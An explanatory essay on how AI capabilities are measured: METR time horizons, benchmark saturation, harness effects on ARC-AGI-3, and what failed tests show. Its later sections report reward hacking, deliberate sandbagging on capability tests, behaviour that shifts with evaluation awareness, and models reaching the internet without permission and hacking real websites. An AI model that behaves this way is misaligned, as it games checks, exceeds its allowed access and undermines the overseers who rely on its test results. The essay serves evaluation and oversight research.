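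An index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three metrics, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have tried to improve their models there. Epoch AI cautions that harder-to-check tasks may not have seen the same speedup. For similar reasons, an index made mostly of coding and mathematics benchmarks would give poor warning of biological risk.

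A high position on an index doesn't establish that a model is good enough for a particular job, either. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from the organisation's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

### Too few long tasks, and uncertain human times

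To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made its horizon difficult to measure. METR estimated it at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model's successes gave a lower bound, but it failed too few long tasks to give a useful upper bound. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy."

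If horizons double every four months, the range from 5 to 66 hours corresponds to about 15 months of progress. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. Lee notes that this apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact. In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

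A shallow slope makes this worse. With the slope from the Opus 4.5 example, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon succeeds on about 60%. A tester using 16-hour tasks alone would need nearly 400 independent tasks per model to detect that difference reliably. Giving both models the same tasks and including tasks of other lengths would help, but a handful of long tasks would still be far too few.

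When the data are this thin, choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. In January 2026 METR also moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that each model's horizon changed somewhat but that the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals. This is only mildly reassuring, because the intervals were wide enough that an estimate could change considerably and still fall within them.

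The human times are uncertain as well. METR's calculation treats them as known, but some are based on a few successful attempts, and others are estimates for tasks where METR had no reliable completion time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation, which widened the confidence intervals for the models' results by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because those who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

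The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the growth rate stays the same. An error of 2.3 times would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about five months. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the growth rate would be wrong too.

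Other definitions of the horizon can be even more sensitive to the human baseline. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines it as the task length at which a model's success curve crosses the human one, instead of using a fixed success rate. This gives Claude Opus 4.5 the 444 billion minutes in the title, but the horizon drops to 35.9 minutes if properly motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks as METR's testers did. Its author defends the exercise as a warning against reading too much into horizons at a fixed success rate, and points out that the estimated date of human-level performance moves only from early to late 2026.

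To fit its curve, METR also assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and estimates the relation from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 is 27 minutes, near the upper end of the range where difficulty hardly rises and a small change in success rates can change the horizon a lot.

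Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He objects to its contrived tasks and to its small, biased sample of human testers. The reanalysis suggests that the sample is a bigger problem for the absolute horizons than for the trend. His objection to the tasks is harder to answer with statistics, because more precise measurement would not make the tasks realistic.

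### Cheating and broken tasks

A model can get credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before deciding whether to change the scores.

How testers score runs in which the model cheats can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 40 and cheats in 20. The success rate is 40% if testers count cheating as failure, 50% if they exclude those runs, and 60% if they count them as successes. With the slope from the Opus 4.5 example, the 50% horizon would be 8, 16 or 32 hours, respectively.

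None of the three choices is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have done the task without cheating. Excluding runs with cheating assumes that the model would have succeeded in them as often as in the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although the ability to trick a scoring program may be worth measuring. Reporting all three results shows readers how much the capability figure depends on the choice.

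Faults in the tasks also distort the results. If 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answers in the key, a model that answers everything correctly will score 95%. This hardly matters when models score 20%, but it makes comparing 94% with 95% nearly worthless. A model that scores above 95% on such a benchmark may have memorised the faulty key. In a time-horizon test, a broken short task counts as a failure at easy work and flattens the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon in particular.

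### Saturation

A test can no longer show how good a model is once the model passes nearly every item. In the logistic formula with a fixed slope, the information an attempt gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of passing the item. An item the model passes half the time gives about 13 times as much information as one it passes 98% of the time.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without a chain of thought, that is, without first writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which made the usual S-shaped curve less appropriate. The resulting estimate of its 50% horizon ranges from 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. AISI's estimate of 30 minutes, based on mathematics alone, is in the same range.

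One way to avoid a ceiling is to measure how much a model improves something instead of whether it passes. METR's "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which a human and a model achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. The six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their horizons were between $0 and $3,300.

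Graded scores are still noisy. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 at first seemed to speed up the training, but closer checks showed that the gains were random variation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, respectively.

### METR's capability update of November 2026

METR published a larger revision of its measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for abilities that could speed up AI research. They warn in the second half of the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

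Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that on the new suite, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The earlier estimate was every four months. The new rate means tenfold growth in a year instead of eightfold, but the two doubling times differ by only 10%, too little to establish an acceleration.

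Longer tasks address the missing ceiling, but they are expensive to calibrate. If three people each attempted twenty week-long tasks, METR would pay for more than a year of skilled work, and some attempts would fail. Open-ended tasks have a different problem, since no program can check the answers. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The strength of this evidence depends on how many designs they saw. After ten failures, for example, a true success rate of one in four would still be plausible. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

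Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the result, so models may improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure. According to Newsroom America, the central question is how far this progress carries over to work whose results are hard to judge or take a long time to show, such as deciding what to research next.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the rate at which its agents completed two-to-four-hour research tasks without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. These rates are far below what a week-long horizon would suggest. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what models can do in real work, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success has grown much more slowly than forecasts based on the chart imply.

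As a rough check, the time-horizon formula can be applied to the midpoints of OpenAI's two bands. The resulting 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because the curve became flatter. Naam's complaint about slow growth therefore looks right at 80% success but much weaker at 50%. These estimates are weak because the curve is fitted to only two bands, and three of the four horizons (all but the October 50% figure) lie well below the shortest task in the data. OpenAI's tasks come from real research, which depends on context that METR's self-contained tests leave out, so part of the gap between OpenAI's and METR's horizons reflects the kind of work and not an error in either measurement.

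## What does it show when a model fails a test?

Success in a capability test is more informative than failure. If a model breaks into a practice network without cheating, it has the ability to do so, at least with those tools, that budget and that network. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have set up the attempt badly. Developers still rely on failures, because they usually base a decision to release a model with ordinary protections on a claim that it cannot do something.

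### What "cannot" requires

How reassuring a failure is depends on how often the test would catch a model that does have the ability. Let m be the miss rate, the chance that such a model fails anyway, and suppose that a model without the ability always fails. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds of ability after a failure = m × odds before it

If there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability before it is tested, and models with the ability fail the test half the time, a failure lowers that chance to 33%. If models with the ability fail only 10% of the time, the chance falls to 9%, and if they fail about 1% of the time, it falls to 1%.

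Extra runs lower the miss rate only if their failures have separate causes. Testers learn little more from a hundred runs with the same broken tool than from one. If there is a 10% chance that the setup hides the ability completely, the miss rate can't fall below 10%, no matter how many runs they do.

A low score alone does not show that a model lacks a capability. The test must not be harder than the real task for irrelevant reasons, and the model must have software and a computing budget at least as good as an attacker would give it. Neither safety training nor deliberate underperformance can be the reason for the low score, and a little extra training must not be enough to give the model the capability. Even then, the conclusion holds only for a certain amount of effort, and someone may later find a better method that overturns it.

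A developer can also be right that a model can't do something without having shown it. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It based its own view partly on its own tests and on the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any key domain. A lack of such reports becomes evidence only after release, too late to inform the decision to release the model.

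### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because the model was run in two different harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

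| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

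Higher spending can't explain the gap, because the Provider Adapter runs cost less at every setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning on the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness by 34 points. The benchmark also scores how few actions a player needs, so Astra's score of 62.7% doesn't mean it left 37% of the games unfinished. But a tester with only the Standard harness would have greatly underestimated Astra.

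Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with its maker's own features. For a dangerous ability, the higher score is the relevant one if attackers can use those features too. Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage did this when it compared Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

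OpenAI had found the problem in July because Sol's low scores puzzled it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first level. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations, Sol solved all six. The low score made OpenAI's model look weak, so the company had a good reason to look for a better harness. A developer testing for a dangerous ability has the opposite incentive, because a better harness can only make the model look more dangerous and its release harder to justify. Low scores that suit the developer therefore deserve a closer look than ones that embarrass it, though this incentive isn't evidence that companies make too little effort.

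To check for weak elicitation, developers vary the harness and the token budget. If the score keeps rising, they haven't found the model's limit. Mythos Preview, for example, was still making progress on AISI's simulated network at 100 million tokens. A score that levels off is better evidence of a real limit, but the harness may be what limits it. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% at the three highest settings. Anyone who saw only those figures could easily have concluded that the model was near its ceiling.

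### Refusals and missing training

Refusals are the easiest cause of false reassurance to find, because they usually appear in the record of a run. A model that refuses 40% of the tasks and solves half of the rest scores 30%, though it might have scored 50% if it had tried them all. Developers search the records for refusals and test versions of the model with less safety training. These methods work well for outright refusals but less well for vague or incomplete answers, which look the same as ignorance. The version with less safety training also has different weights, and if its developer trained it less thoroughly on long tasks, it may fail for that reason.

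A model can also fail because nobody trained it for the task, even if it already has most of the necessary skills. Developers can check this by fine-tuning it on examples. To test this method, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform like weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore it fully. The researchers knew the ability was there, so they could measure whether fine-tuning recovered it, which developers normally can't do when they test for a dangerous ability.

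Fine-tuning is less reliable without good demonstrations, for example when the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who would write them. This makes it harder to use in testing for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns expertise that perhaps a few hundred people have. Fine-tuning a model to help with weapons also creates a more dangerous model that the developer then has to protect.

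A model that passes a test after training on ten examples presumably had the ability already, while one that passes after ten thousand may have learned it from them. The difference matters little if the concern is a well-funded thief who has the weights and can afford the same training, but it matters more if the concern is an amateur who can only use the public product.

### Sandbagging

In all these cases, the model was trying to do well, and better testing would have helped it. Sandbagging is harder to deal with because the model deliberately underperforms. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warned in its August 2026 risk report that a model could temporarily lower its performance on tests of dangerous abilities, either on human instructions or by its own choice. A misaligned model might do so to improve its chances of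 being deployed or to reduce monitoring.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) says that models from as early as 2024, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have strategically underperformed, or "sandbagged", on capability tests. Apollo, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, ran the experiments behind this finding to see whether models could deceive in pursuit of a goal. The experiments show that models can sandbag, but not how often they do so in ordinary tests.

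To check whether a model is underperforming, developers can compare its score in a dangerous field with what its general ability would predict, read its written reasoning, examine its internal activity, or fine-tune it and see whether the score jumps. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind test of such methods. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Methods that relied on the models' outputs failed, while methods that examined their internals looked more promising but were also unreliable.

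Training on correct demonstrations was the most effective way to restore performance. It also improved some models that had not been underperforming, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. This is a minor drawback for a capability evaluation, because the developer mainly wants to know what the model can do, and the higher score helps answer that whatever caused the lower one. A bigger problem is that people had built the underperformance into these models. A model that started to sandbag without anyone intending it might respond differently to the extra training.

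Small reductions in effort are harder still to detect. thezvi expects that conscious sandbagging will probably get caught over time, but he is less confident about underperformance caused by something like a lack of motivation, which he thinks already exists to some degree. This underperformance could be spread thinly over thousands of tasks. A model making slightly less effort would get the same scores as a slightly weaker one, and evaluators couldn't tell them apart without an independent measure of what the model could have done.

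### Evaluation awareness

When a model recognises a capability test but has no reason to underperform, its score may still be sound. Recognition matters more in tests of a model's tendencies, because it may be enough to improve the model's behaviour. The danger in capability tests is that a model able to tell tests from real use could sandbag, deliberately underperforming only in the tests.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, had risen from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. To find out whether this awareness changes behaviour, they edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 in tests where it could take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted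 such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation that awareness affects behaviour. However, the evidence comes from one model, and the edited reasoning may not be typical of what it would have written.

A rough calculation shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests could distort the results. If a model takes covert actions in 13.2% of the tests it recognises and 24.2% of those it doesn't, and it recognises 20.6% of them, the measured rate would be 21.9%, about a tenth below the true rate of 24.2%. If it recognised every test, the measured rate would be 13.2%, little more than half the true rate. These figures come from different experiments, so the calculation is only an illustration, but it suggests that awareness at the 2025 level would bias an average moderately. It would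 be much worse if a model misbehaved only when confident that nobody was testing it, because no average from tests would reveal that.

Developers usually look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it is aware of being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's study of Mythos Preview, which found unwritten awareness in 6.5% of cases and written awareness in 0.8%. Anthropic used probes, simple programs that look for a pattern in a model's internal activity, and a tool that translates this activity into words. With a later version of such a tool, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. These rates could be too high or too low because nobody has an independent record of what a model has recognised, but they suggest that reading the reasoning alone misses most cases.

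Anthropic has also tried suppressing the internal patterns associated with recognising a test. This somewhat increased certain kinds of misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. That is consistent with the models having behaved better because they recognised they were being tested, though suppressing these patterns may also change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators without access to a model's internals must assume that the model is always aware of being tested and that this materially affects their results. This is a reasonable precaution, but the data don't show that the assumption is always true. In OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use, for instance, models that often reasoned about a test looked worse in it, not better. Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real tasks, but if measured awareness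 then drops, they can't easily tell whether the model recognises fewer tests or only writes about them less.

### The argument that models cannot hide

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) depends heavily on the claim that the company's models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to assess and control them. This is the first claim in the report's misalignment section, and it covers the most capable models Anthropic had in mid-July, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

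Anthropic has not observed its models pursuing severely harmful aims across many situations. This could mean that the models have no such aims or that they hide them well. The claim that they can't hide them makes this evidence usable, because if it is true, the first explanation becomes much more likely. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic says many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

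Anthropic's evidence is that the models do badly at the skills concealment would require: reasoning without writing it down, keeping relevant thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and acting only when they are unlikely to get caught. A model might need several of these skills at once to carry out a long plan in secret, so weakness in any of them would make that harder.

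But these are also failed tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities could presumably hide them from the tests designed to find them. The miss rate m would then be close to 1 for exactly the models that Anthropic is worried about, and a failure would hardly change the odds that a model has such capabilities. thezvi similarly objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, though he still considers the claim probably true for now.

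There are two good replies to the worry that a model failed a test by hiding its abilities. First, models improve gradually. Before one could hide its abilities completely, an earlier one would probably have scored fairly well and been unable to hide what it could do, which would have warned Anthropic. Second, some of the evidence doesn't depend on the models' cooperation. thezvi accepts that Anthropic's tool for translating a model's internal activity into words provides some reassurance, because a model may have much less control over that activity than over its answers.

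Anthropic acknowledges four limitations in the report that weaken both replies. Relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case there might be no intermediate model to serve as a warning. Evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, which would mean that the tools for detecting it miss many cases. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company thinks, and some misalignment confined to particular situations might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Anthropic is right to list these limitations, but they concern the argument's premises rather than its details, so it's hard to say how much confidence in it should remain.

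METR raised related objections to earlier versions of the argument. In its review of a 2025 pilot report, METR wrote that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations wouldn't make obvious. It considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 still listed limited reliability on complex tasks as a reason the model couldn't undermine its own assessment. In its review of that report, METR (2026) said its main disagreement was about the possible effect of evaluation awareness. Unreliability is a weaker reason to trust an assessment when the model can complete a 32-step attack. By April 2026, Anthropic had separate headings for opaque reasoning, secret keeping, careful action and sandbagging in its report on Mythos Preview.

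METR also reviewed the August version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Outside agreement like this is useful, but it can't replace tests that Anthropic didn't run.

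Developers can miss a model's misbehavior even when the model doesn't hide it, if nobody checks. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, which Anthropic noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Evidence that models are bad at hiding is therefore reassuring only if monitoring is also effective. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

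### Deciding when the tests can't rule it out

As models improve, companies run out of tests that the models fail. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Without failed tests to cite, a company can no longer show that a model lacks an ability.

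In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, and Axios reported that the company was slowing the release for this reason. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, making it the first OpenAI model at that level. It began a limited release two days later.

Astra's published scores show why ruling out the Critical level would have been difficult. According to the blogger Simon Willison, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of exploiting software flaws. A perfect score can't support a claim that the model lacks the ability, and the failures on ExploitGym are only weak support, because an attacker needs only some exploits to work. On a test of reverse engineering, Astra solved 99.2% of tasks within four attempts.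 If every task were equally hard and the attempts independent, a success rate of about 70% per attempt would produce that result. A test that allowed only one attempt would then have recorded failures on about 30% of tasks, even though the model could nearly always solve them by trying again.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it treated the model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make biological or chemical weapons (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, which requires replacing the scarce expertise needed for novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That is compatible with the CB-2 decision, because significant help can fall short of replacing a world-leading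 specialist. But no test result marks the boundary between the two, and Anthropic did not treat uncertainty alone as a reason to apply the stricter designation.

The case for doing so rests on the unequal costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a model has the ability, L the loss that stronger protections would prevent if it does, and c the cost of those protections. A developer should add them if:

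p × L > c

If the loss from a capable model without protections would be a hundred times the cost of the protections, a developer should add them whenever the probability that the model has the ability is above 1%. Suppose the odds were even before the test, and the test misses the ability 10% of the time. If the model fails, the probability that it has the ability is still about 9%, so the developer should add the protections. Being unable to rule out an ability can therefore be a sound reason to act, but it is a poor reason to say that the model has the ability.

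Precaution also burdens legitimate users, though. In a reply that thezvi reprints, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei says the company's biological filters block enough legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their own more permissive models. He also says Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger cyber safeguards. If companies designated every model they were uncertain about, they would place such burdens on many harmless users and might come under pressure to weaken the protections that a designation requires.

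Precautionary designation also leaves the judgement with the developer. The company chooses the tests, decides how hard to try to elicit the ability, and decides how much doubt is enough to act on. It can also change the threshold, as Anthropic did when it revised CB-2 in May 2026, shortly before releasing Mythos 5. thezvi worries that the new definition covers only the replacement of scarce expertise and leaves out other ways a model could help. Outsiders can't easily find out whether the revision changed the decision on Mythos 5.

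thezvi expects companies to modify or work around a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it when the danger is obvious. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what look like good release decisions. He still wants them to honour thresholds they consider too strict in a particular case, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the threshold shouldn't count. OpenAI's designation of Astra is evidence that a developer can decide against its own commercial interest. But METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the July models might have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research, even though both considered the catastrophic risk low. A rule to act when in doubt doesn't settle such a case, because the developer still decides whether there is enough doubt.

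## How does a company measure whether its models speed up its own research?

A model that helps with its developer's research could lead to a successor sooner, which could speed up the research even more. The developer would then have less and less time to test each model before using it to build the next. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for the speed of the company's progress. *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, by Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the threshold as the point where AI lets Anthropic make two years of research progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

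METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, calls this the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The policy covers acceleration that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so the company can cross the threshold based on a forecast. Measuring "two years of progress in one" requires a baseline. Anthropic could compare its current pace with its past pace, but the difference would also reflect other changes, such as hiring. Comparing it with the pace Anthropic would have today without AI isolates AI's contribution, but nobody can observe that pace because no company will stop using AI for a year to measure it. Anthropic used this no-AI comparison in its August 2026 risk report, where, according to Benzinga (2026), it did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast.

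A speed-up for individual researchers is also different from a speed-up for the whole company. If AI makes a share a of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole gets faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

If half of a project's time goes into writing code and the other half into waiting for training runs, writing the code 12 times as fast makes the project only 1.85 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. People can do somewhat better than this calculation suggests by switching to projects that need more code and less waiting.

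### What outsiders can't see

An outsider can plot the benchmark scores of Anthropic's public models against their release dates, but this leaves out the newest models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, in July, August–September and September–October 2026. A release date also doesn't show when a model started to help with research. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) considers the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment.

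The company's hidden lead in scores may be fairly small. dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that, on METR's chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates. At the recent growth rate of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress.

Internal data matter more for finding out why progress has sped up. An outsider who sees benchmark scores rising faster can't tell whether the company hired more people, used more computing power, found a better training method or got more help from AI. thezvi lists the records that METR used to separate these causes, including headcount, training compute, spending on AI agents, and historical data on algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. It measures research output more directly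 than benchmark scores do, but it is also the kind of information a company would least want its competitors to have.

### Research tasks, code and agents

Companies can give a model research tasks and see how well it does. Anthropic tests each new model by having it try to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. On Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. All these figures come from Anthropic, and nobody has audited them.

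How much a model can speed up test code depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code left, so making it 52 times as fast doesn't mean that Anthropic can train models 52 times as fast. In the public training contest that METR used, where people had already worked hard on the code, the best models gained only 1% to 1.5%. Tasks like these also come with a goal and a way to check the answer, whereas researchers spend much of their effort deciding what to try. Models did badly when Kinniment and colleagues set them the more open-ended task of designing AI evaluations.

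OpenAI, which says it has an automated "research intern", publishes how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. For tasks of two to eight hours, the rate at least doubled between March and October 2026, but remained below 50%. Real tasks are harder to prepare for than a fixed test, but the mix of tasks can change, so a higher rate could partly reflect staff learning which tasks to hand over. The measure also leaves out partial help. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, so OpenAI's measure would miss most of this effect. Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's internal data to argue that forecasts overrate AI's abilities, but hardly covers Anthropic because it hasn't released data of the same detail and quality.

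Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged about eight times as much code as in earlier years. The 80% share is a poor measure of speed, because the remaining code may take most of the engineers' time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It adds that the company doesn't reward staff for how many lines they write, which removes one reason to inflate the count.

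Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate what an eightfold increase in code implies for a researcher's total output. A commenter on his post reasoned that if every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work, and coding used to take half the time, then even instant coding could at most double the number of projects, and the amount of code with it. For code to grow eightfold, coding would have to have taken at least seven-eighths of the time. It seems more likely that people now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as experiments with a small chance of working. That code has some value, but probably less per line than the code they would have written anyway. The size of the speed-up depends on how much less. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

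Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, or "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt with human oversight. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but had not reached full autonomy in any area.

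This is a fast change, but it doesn't translate directly into faster research. If the 26% referred to human working time and Claude's part took no human time, staff would get 1.35 times as much done, if nothing else changed. The real effect could be larger because AI also helps with the rest of the work, or smaller because people still supervise Claude and wait for computing time. The share can also rise because AI makes some kinds of work easier and the company does more of them. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI-generated work is risky.

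### Asking the staff

Surveys can cover work that tasks and code counts miss. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to answer informal polls on the company's Slack. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain isn't the same as faster progress for the company.

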